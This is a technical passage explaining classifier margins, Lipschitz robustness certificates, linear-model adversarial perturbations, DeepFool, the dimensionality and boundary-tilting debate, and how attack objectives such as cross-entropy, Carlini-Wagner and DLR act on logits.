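A single network uses the same last layer for every image, so comparing margins within it makes more sense. Ngnawé and colleagues found that logit and input margins ranked images similarly in most of the adversarially trained networks they tested. This pattern is empirical, however, and a guarantee requires a limit on how far the logits can move.

### If every logit moves by less than m/2

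The simplest guarantee concerns only the logits. Suppose the classifier is correct with margin m, and a perturbation changes every logit by less than m/2. The true class's logit stays above z_y − m/2. Every other logit starts at z_y − m or lower and rises by less than m/2, so it stays below z_y − m/2. The true class therefore still has the largest logit, and the prediction doesn't change.

Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the true class has the logit of 3. The prediction stays the same if each logit moves by less than 1. If logits could move by 1, the true class's logit could fall to 2 while the runner-up's rose to 2, producing a tie. Staying within this limit is not always necessary, since adding 100 to every logit exceeds it without changing the prediction.

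The argument holds regardless of what changes the logits. Li and colleagues apply it to small random changes in a model's weights, in an equivalent form: if no logit changes by more than γ/2, the margin changes by at most γ.

### From logits to perturbation size

To say anything about images, one needs to know how fast the logits can change as the image does. The map from images to logits is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if

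‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

L is then a limit on how much the network can amplify any change to its input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that a correct prediction with margin m survives every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L)

To prove this, let a be the change in the true class's logit and b the change in a rival's, so that the gap between them changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), |a − b| is at most √2·√(a² + b²). The quantity √(a² + b²) is at most the Euclidean norm of the change in the full logit vector, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, which is less than m for any δ within the bound. Since every rival's logit started at least m below the true class's, the true class's logit is still the largest after the perturbation.

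No single logit can change by more than L‖δ‖₂, so the m/2 rule alone would give a radius of m/(2L). The bound with √2 is larger because the ℓ2 norm of the whole logit change is at most L‖δ‖₂, so two logits cannot both change by that much. If images and logits are both measured in ℓ∞ instead, both logits can change by the full amount and the factor is 2 again. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the general radius for an ℓp norm as m/(2^(1−1/p)·L).

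For example, a margin of 2 and an L of 10 give a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 with the same margin would require an L below about 2.8. The bound also solves the scale problem, because multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second version that treats the last layer separately. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L_h, a perturbation δ moves the features by at most L_h‖δ‖₂, so the prediction stays the same under any perturbation smaller than the feature margin divided by L_h. The input margin is therefore at least this large, which links all three margins.

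If the calculation uses the predicted class instead of the true one, it needs no label, and once L is known it takes one ordinary run of the network. The result then guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong about an image also gets a certificate, guaranteeing that it will remain wrong for every nearby image.

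### A local version of the bound

A single L for all images is a crude measure because a network can be steep in some places and flat in others. Hein and Andriushchenko had already proved a guarantee that depends only on how the network behaves near the image. It uses the gradient gap, the norm of the difference between two logits' input gradients, ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖. For ℓ2 perturbations, this is the fastest rate at which a small change to the image can close the difference between logits z_y and z_j.

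If the gradient gap between classes y and j never exceeds G on the straight line from x to x + δ, the gap between their logits shrinks by at most G‖δ‖₂. Class j's logit therefore cannot equal class y's until ‖δ‖₂ reaches (z_y − z_j)/G, where the logits are measured at x. To use this, one chooses a radius R and finds the largest gradient gap for each rival class within R of x. The guaranteed radius is the smallest of the resulting ratios, or R if that is smaller, because the gradient bounds hold only within R. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one can try several and keep the largest guaranteed radius.

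Suppose there is one rival class, its logit is 2 below the predicted class's, and the gradient gap stays below 4 within distance 1 of the image. The guaranteed radius is then 0.5. If the gradient gap stays below 3.2 within distance 0.6, the guaranteed radius increases to 0.6. For a linear classifier, the gradient gap is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the input margin.

The largest gradient gap over a whole ball is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds on it for networks with one hidden layer, but they warn that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers. Measuring the gradient gap only at the image takes little computation but guarantees nothing, because the gap may be larger a short distance away.

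### Why global bounds are often too loose

The global guarantee has a similar difficulty, since computing the smallest valid L for a deep network is NP-hard. People usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the constant is 1.

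The product is always a valid L, but it can be far too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product bound holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the specific properties of functions such as ReLU, whose slope always lies between 0 and 1.

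These overestimates multiply with depth, so an excess factor of 2 per layer becomes about 10^15 after 50 layers. Khromov and Singh compared the product bound for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, with the steepest response they found on a sample of 200,000 ImageNet images. The bound was larger by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, the product was already around 10^27. With an L of that size, a margin of 20 would guarantee a radius of about 10^−26, while the smallest possible change to one colour value in a stored image is 1/255.

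The true constant lies between the two figures, and Khromov and Singh argue that it is much closer to the lower one, at least near realistic images. They searched blends of the most sensitive ImageNet images in a smaller network, ResNet18, and the responses were less than twice as strong. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample the whole input space densely, the dense sample's maximum was 144, close to the lower estimate of 136 and well below the product bound of 389. This is reasonable evidence about typical behaviour, but a guarantee can't rest on it, because a search may miss the steepest point.

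Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound is for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, enough to cover a one-step change in about nine pixels. The median perturbation needed for an attack was 0.97, roughly 80 times larger. They estimated that a factor of about 40 came from calculating L layer by layer, and only 1.13 from using one constant for the whole input space instead of a local one. The remaining factor of 1.8 was the gap between the local bound and the attack. The factor of 40 may be somewhat too high, since they compared the calculated L with the steepest slope they could find. A small guaranteed radius is therefore weak evidence that an image is easy to attack.

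Even an exact global constant could be a poor measure of sensitivity near a given image. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp transitions would determine L, but most images would be far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds on sensitivity were up to eight times smaller than those from the global method. Part of that improvement came from bounding the difference between two logits directly, whereas the global method bounded each logit separately and added the results.

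The product method gives no finite bound for standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so their sensitivity to changes in the input can grow without limit as the input grows. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of its input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant either when that deviation can approach zero. A large margin guarantees nothing in these cases, and Brau and colleagues make the general point that it is no evidence of robustness without a known and small Lipschitz constant.

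The bounds become useful when designers control a network's L from the start. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their small network with √2·c·L added to every wrong class's logit, so that the loss stayed high until an image had enough margin to guarantee a radius of c. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, within a factor of about 1.7 of the size of the perturbations that attacks found. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, the same method reduced clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%, or to 86% with a stronger setting.

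More recent designs build the whole network from layers with a constant of 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this in *LipNeXt* with up to two billion weights, mostly in orthogonal matrices, which preserve vector length. In a network with L = 1, a margin of only 0.2 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Their best ImageNet model for that radius classified 57.0% of clean test images correctly and had a guarantee for 41.2%. A separate model trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and had a guarantee for 22.4%. The ordinary networks in the cosine comparison above all exceeded 80% on clean ImageNet images, helped by training on a larger dataset.

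## How a perturbation changes the margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier applies its class vectors directly to the input, so its ℓ2 feature margin and ℓ2 input margin are the same distance. One can therefore calculate exactly what one can only estimate or bound in a deep network. The true class y leads class j by

z_y − z_j = (w_y − w_j)·x + b_y − b_j

and adding a perturbation δ to x changes this lead by

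(w_y − w_j)·δ

The biases and x cancel, so a given perturbation δ changes the lead by the same amount for every image, and doubling δ doubles the change.

The logit margin is the smallest of the leads, and after the perturbation it is

m(x + δ) = min over j ≠ y of [(z_y − z_j) + (w_y − w_j)·δ]

As δ grows in a fixed direction, the margin changes linearly until a different class has the highest logit among the incorrect classes. The margin's slope can only decrease at that point, so once the margin starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as fast.

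### The most damaging perturbation within a budget

Let d_j = w_y − w_j. To shrink the margin of class y over class j, an attacker should choose the perturbation δ that makes d_j·δ as negative as the budget allows. The best δ depends on the norm that limits its size.

- With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker should move straight against d_j, with δ = −ε·d_j/‖d_j‖₂. The lead falls by ε‖d_j‖₂. Any sideways movement would use up budget without changing the lead.
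- With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each entry separately and should change all of them by the full ε, with δ = −ε·sign(d_j). The lead falls by ε‖d_j‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

If d_j is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1, the best ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.06, 0.08), which lowers the lead by 0.5. The best ℓ∞ perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers it by 0.7.

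In both cases the damage is ε times the dual norm of d_j, which is the largest value that d_j·δ can take when δ has size 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The smallest perturbation that brings class j level with the true class therefore has size

(z_y − z_j) / (dual norm of w_y − w_j)

Which rival is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose two rivals both trail by 1, one with d = (3, 0) and the other with d = (2, 2). In ℓ2 the first is nearer, at a distance of 0.33 against 0.35. In ℓ∞ the first is still at 0.33, but the second is nearer, at 0.25, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change both coordinates by the full budget.

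### DeepFool and the nearest face

The inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class form a convex polyhedron, and each face lies on the boundary with a rival class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this geometry. It computes the distance from an image to each rival's boundary and takes the minimum, which is the feature margin calculated on the input itself. The smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation goes straight to the nearest boundary. For ℓ∞, the attack replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator of the distance formula with the ℓ1 norm, and the perturbation's direction with its sign.

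A linear classifier needs only one such step. In a deep network, DeepFool replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the step for that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it. The procedure is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation in a network.

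The following example shows an attack on an input whose nearest decision boundary is not the one with the runner-up class. The classifier has no biases, and its class vectors are A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−4, 8). The input (1, 0.6) has logits 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so A leads B by 0.8 and C by 1.2.

| Rival | Lead of A | w_A − w_j | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | (2, −2) | 0.8/2.83 = 0.28 | 0.8/4 = 0.20 |
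| C | 1.2 | (6, −8) | 1.2/10 = 0.12 | 1.2/14 = 0.086 |

C trails A by more than B does, but its boundary with A is less than half as far from the input. Moving the input by (−0.072, 0.096), a distance of 0.12, gives (0.928, 0.696) and the logits 1.856, 1.392 and 1.856. This raises C's logit by 1.056 and B's by only 0.192. The logits of A and C are now equal, and moving slightly further in the same direction puts C ahead.

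Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir prove the same rule for linear classifiers in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. They describe the lead as the distance a rival has to make up and the norm of w_y − w_j as the rival's speed, so C is about 3.5 times as fast as B. They use the ratio of distance to speed to choose target classes in deep networks.

An attack aimed at the runner-up, B, needs a larger perturbation than B's ratio of lead to dual norm, 0.28. That ratio is the distance to the nearest point where A and B have equal logits, (0.8, 0.8). Both logits are 1.6 there, but C's is 3.2, and the prediction changes to C on the way, after a distance of 0.121. The classifier predicts B only if both entries of the input are negative, which requires a perturbation of at least 1.17. In general, the ratio is only a lower bound for a targeted attack, because the target's logit must exceed those of all other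 classes, not just the true class. The minimum ratio over the rival classes is still exact for an untargeted attack, which succeeds as soon as any rival's logit exceeds that of the true class.

### How small changes add up

An ℓ∞ attacker gains from every pixel at once. Take an image with 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and let the weights of the true class and a rival differ by 0.05 per pixel on average, ignoring signs. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the lead by

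784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

Each pixel changes the margin by only 0.005, but together these changes cancel a margin that corresponded to odds of about 50 to 1. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly offset one another. If every weight difference had a size of exactly 0.05, the standard deviation of their total would be 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14. This is 28 times smaller than the adversarial change, so a classifier can tolerate random noise and still be easy to attack.

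Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If an input has n entries, the weights have mean absolute value m and each entry can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to εmn. This maximum grows with n even when ε is fixed, so they concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

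In practice, εmn grows more slowly than n, because m usually shrinks as n increases. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that the usual random starting weights have a variance of 1/n, which keeps a unit's output at the same scale however many inputs it has. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, so εmn grows like n/√n = √n. Going from 784 pixels to 40,000 would multiply it by about 7 instead of 51.

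This growth depends on how the budget scales with the number of pixels n. Weights of size 1/√n have an ℓ2 norm that doesn't depend on n, so a fixed ℓ2 budget can reduce the margin by the same amount at every image size. But changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the ℓ2 budget grow at this rate, reasoning that what people notice depends on the change per pixel. The largest reduction in the margin then grows as √n under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

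### Two linear classifiers on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the argument on logistic regression, which is softmax with two classes, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Only the difference w between the two class vectors matters here, so FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. It adds the same pattern, ±ε·sign(w), to every 3 and the reverse to every 7. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They do not report the model's confidence in these mistakes.

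The second model was a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits. At the same perturbation budget, it had an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. With ten classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the directions towards the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, so FGSM may miss the worst perturbation. The worst-case error rate could only have been slightly higher.

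These results show that a model without any nonlinear layers can fail almost completely under attack. They are weaker evidence about imperceptible changes, because a budget of 0.25 is about eight times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the altered pixels are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the budget is reasonable because people can still read the altered digits easily.

### The objection that dimension is not enough

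Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a perturbation's effect may grow with the number of pixels n, but so does the score of the clean image. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n increases, both grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same.

To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise to both versions. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which seeks the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbations needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and about 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, the typical change was 0.164 per pixel in the small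 images and 0.155 in the large ones, so it hardly differed even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

Copying each pixel k times and dividing its weight equally among the copies leaves the logits and the ℓ1 norm of the weights unchanged, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary also stays the same. In this example the weights shrink like 1/n, where n is the input dimension, whereas the random initial weights that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analyse shrink only like 1/√n. Extra dimensions reduce the distance to the boundary when the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows faster than the logit margin.

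Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images per class ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the SVM's boundary, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

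#### Tilting the boundary

Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer, so its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. Tanay and Griffin measure how far another classifier's weight vector turns away from this direction, and call the result the deviation angle θ. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means μ₁ and μ₂, each mean lies at a distance of

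½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖·cos θ

from it. At 0 degrees the means are as far from the boundary as possible. At 80 degrees only 17% of that distance is left.

Such a tilt may barely affect accuracy if it is towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin consider Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings a point on the first axis about six times closer to the boundary. The difference would not show up on ordinary test images, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an image in the direction with little variance.

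Tilting the class vector away from the line between the class means can improve accuracy on clean inputs while moving the boundary closer to the means. In the earlier Gaussian example with class means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the best class vector, (1, 10), is 79 degrees away from that line. The best classifier would make errors on 7.9% of inputs, compared with 15.6% for the nearest-centroid classifier, but its boundary is only 0.20 from each mean, compared with 1.00.

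Other tilts only help the classifier memorise its training set. On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin varied the SVM's regularisation, the setting that discourages large weights. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. At the weak end, training error approached zero while test error rose. The weights there looked like random noise and favoured directions of low variance.

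The same thing happened when 5% of the black-and-white images were replaced with pure noise. A regularised SVM kept a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every noise image, its angle rose to 87 degrees, and barely visible high-frequency patterns could fool it. These patterns looked much more like the perturbations that fool deep networks than the smudges that fool an ordinary linear classifier on MNIST.

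Regularisation helped only when the SVM worked on raw pixels. In one test, Tanay and Griffin first applied whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance and so magnifies the directions in which images barely differ. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation with a length of around 10^−18 could change its answer. The length is this small partly because whitening magnified rounding errors until they looked like signal, but the result still shows that a classifier can have high test accuracy and an almost arbitrarily small input margin.

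#### Weighing the two accounts

The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues is correct and shows that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity. Their stronger claim, that high enough dimension is sufficient to produce them, is wrong for linear classifiers, as the half-black, half-white images show. The smallest perturbation that closes the logit margin between two classes has a norm equal to that margin divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Both the input dimension and the tilt of the decision boundary can affect the margin and the dual norm.

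Tanay and Griffin show how that ratio can become tiny without any loss of accuracy. However, their resizing experiment doesn't show that resolution is harmless in general, because interpolation adds pixels without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and trained separate deep networks on each size. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical change per colour value needed to fool 90% of the images fell from 0.016 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.007 at 400 × 400. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible. More detail may well provide more low-variance directions along which a boundary can tilt, in which case the two accounts would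 describe parts of the same process.

The deviation angle measures fragility only in ℓ2. If the two class means are μ and −μ and the boundary passes through the origin, the ℓ∞ distance from μ to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖₁. This distance is largest when all the weight is on the single feature with the largest mean difference. The nearest-centroid classifier usually spreads its weight much more widely, so training against ℓ∞ attacks favours a different boundary.

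### Logistic regression trained against the worst case

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the logit margin of logistic regression is y(w·x + b). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is −εy·sign(w), and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the image and label. One can therefore write the inner maximum of adversarial training as a formula, without running an attack. The loss for one example becomes

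log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a version that multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would reward large weights on examples labelled −1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the correct form, without a bias term.

The loss resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but the penalty is inside the logarithm. Its effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after the attack. The penalty from an example therefore has little effect once the example's worst-case margin is large, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to shrink the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this difference in a nonlinear network on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient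 of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training set.

With more than two classes, a single perturbation usually can't reduce the correct class's lead over every other class by the maximum amount. Subtracting ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁ from each lead then gives an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy loss rather than its exact value. The smallest lead after this subtraction is still the exact worst-case logit margin, because the margin depends on only one other class at a time.

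#### Which solution training finds

If some w keeps every training example correct under every allowed perturbation, the adversarial loss, like ordinary cross-entropy, has no finite minimiser. The question is then which direction gradient descent settles on. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, it converges to the direction that maximises the smallest worst-case margin,

min over i of (y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖₁), among all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1

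Earlier proofs had required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, far smaller than anyone uses in practice.

One of their datasets is small enough to solve by hand. It has two examples with the label +1, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and an attacker can change each feature by up to 1/4. Without attacks, the direction with the largest margin is (0.89, 0.45). An attacker can reduce the second feature of the first example to zero, so the best direction under attack is (1, 0), which ignores that feature. Switching to this direction increases the ℓ∞ distance from the first example to the boundary from 0.42 to 0.50.

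The condition ‖w‖₂ = 1 comes from gradient descent, not from the attack, and can be a poor match for ℓ∞ perturbations. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) that related optimisers minimise other norms of w among the solutions that classify the training set robustly. An optimiser that favours a small ℓ1 norm should do better on new data when only a few features determine the true label, and its advantage should grow with ε if the inputs are also sparse. When many features matter but each input has few nonzero entries, their bounds are better for ℓ2. In simulations with Gaussian data, the optimisers generalised about equally well without attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks gradient descent had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than the methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm.

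Convergence is also extremely slow. Feng and Paudice show that the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks like (ln ln t)/(ln t) after t steps, and that the two-example dataset attains this rate. For that dataset, the formula gives a distance of about 0.19 (an angle of 11 degrees) after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A model trained for a realistic time may therefore still be some way from the boundary the theorem describes.

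The loss also does not have to fall steadily. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss goes up again infinitely often. The dataset is a single example with one large feature and 16T⁴ tiny ones, all below the budget. The penalty pushes each tiny feature's weight towards zero, but a fixed step overshoots, so the weight keeps changing sign. Each overshoot raises the loss very little, but the increases across all the tiny features add up to more than the reduction from the large feature. This construction requires the number of features to grow with T. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

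## How attack objectives act on the logits

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the most damaging perturbation. In a deep network the attacker has to search for it, usually with PGD, and the search needs an objective, a single number computed from the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of an objective J with respect to the image is

∇ₓJ = Σ (∂J/∂z_c)·∇ₓz_c, where the sum runs over all classes c

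An attack that increases an objective J follows the gradient ∇ₓJ = Σ_c (∂J/∂z_c) ∇ₓz_c. The network determines each logit's gradient ∇ₓz_c, and the objective determines its weight ∂J/∂z_c. A positive weight pushes the logit up, a negative weight pushes it down, and a zero weight leaves it out of the search. Two attacks with different objectives can therefore measure very different robust accuracies on the same network, even with the same budget and number of steps.

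### Cross-entropy and its vanishing gradient

The usual objective is the training loss, L = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)). The first term contributes −1 to the derivative for the true class and nothing for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_c. Hence

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other class j

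This is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the weights are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck. An attack on this loss lowers the cat logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Since the weights add up to zero, the image gradient can also be written as

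∇ₓL = Σ p_j(∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_y), where the sum runs over all j ≠ y

The search thus follows a mix of the directions towards each rival class, weighted 73% to dog and 27% to truck in this example. The attack succeeds if any one rival's logit exceeds the true class's, so moving towards the others may be wasted effort.

The weights in the blend add up to 1 − p_y, which shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows. The table shows the effect of multiplying all of this network's logits by a positive constant, which changes none of its predictions.

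| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Margin | Weight on cat | Weight on dog | Weight on truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 4 | −0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 20 | −2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 300, 100, 0 | 200 | −10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

FGSM and PGD with an ℓ∞ budget use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient does not weaken them, but rounding can remove part or all of the gradient. Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the third row, p_y therefore rounds to exactly 1 and the weight on the cat logit becomes zero, so the attack raises the rival logits without lowering the true one. In the last row, every weight is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit number, about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays at its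 starting point.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without the division, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the measured robustness much more accurate. On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. A stronger version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. For another network, the corresponding accuracies under attack were 89.48% and 0%, although Croce and Hein do not say how much of that difference was due to the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner had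 already found the same rounding problem in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that made logits about 100 times larger.

### The Carlini and Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by leaving softmax out of the objective. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen target class t. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f = max(max z_i − z_t, −κ), where the inner maximum runs over all i ≠ t

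The function f is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit z_t, with a minimum of −κ. While the target trails, f is positive, and reducing it raises z_t and lowers the current top logit with equal weight, however large the gap is. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the result must go. Once the target leads every other class by κ, f stays at −κ and its gradient is zero, so only the first term still drives the search, and it shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 0, the result only has to reach the boundary. With κ = 5, getting the cat photograph classified as a truck requires an image whose truck logit is at least 5 above both others.

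The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner choose it separately for each image by repeated trials. A single value that works throughout the search is much harder to find for objectives based on probabilities. They observed that the target's logit changes almost linearly on the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. In their measurements, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough for the search to make progress at the original image is then around half a million times too large near the boundary, where the objective far outweighs the size of the perturbation and the search overshoots.

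Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST with random targets. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations had an average length of 4.35, against 3.47 for the difference of logits. Three objectives based directly on probabilities failed on roughly half of the images. Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst performer, which is fair only for perturbation size among the objectives that always succeeded.

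An untargeted attack with a fixed budget can use the same idea by maximising

max z_j − z_y, where the maximum runs over all j ≠ y

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The weights are −1 on the true class and +1 on its strongest rival, so the image gradient has the length of the gradient gap between them. It doesn't fade as the margin grows. It does still depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient here too. The constant κ has the same weakness.

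### The difference-of-logits ratio

To remove the dependence on scale, Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), where the maximum runs over all j ≠ y

and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph it is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. Adding 10 to every logit cancels in both differences. Doubling the logits gives −4/6, the same value again. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when another class overtakes the true one.

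The DLR loss divides by z_(1) − z_(3) because dividing by z_(1) − z_(2) would always give exactly −1 on a correctly classified image, leaving no gradient to follow. The third-highest logit also affects which images score well. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 have the same margin as logits of 3, 2 and 1.9, but the first set has a DLR loss of −0.33 and the second −0.91. An attack that maximises this loss therefore favours images in which one wrong class has a logit well above those of the other wrong classes and close to that of the true class, which biases the search towards changing the prediction.

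The weights of the three objectives on the logits 3, 1 and 0 make the difference clear.

| Objective to be maximised | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Margin with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.111 | 0.333 | −0.222 |

Cross-entropy raises the truck logit, the margin objective gives it no weight, and DLR lowers it. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the DLR weights ten times smaller but the logits ten times as sensitive to the image, so the image gradient stays the same.

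A targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class logit in the numerator with the target's logit z_t, and replaces z_(3) in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without the second change, the loss would always equal −1 when the target had the third-highest logit.

Croce and Hein compared the objectives on 43 models defended against ℓ∞ attacks, using Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A stronger attack leaves lower robust accuracy, which averaged 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin objective was at most 5 points better than DLR and up to 21 points worse. The choice of objective made little difference for ℓ2 attacks. Trying several targets helped more. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, attacking nine target classes in turn beat the untargeted DLR attack in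 35 of 36 cases, once by 12 points.

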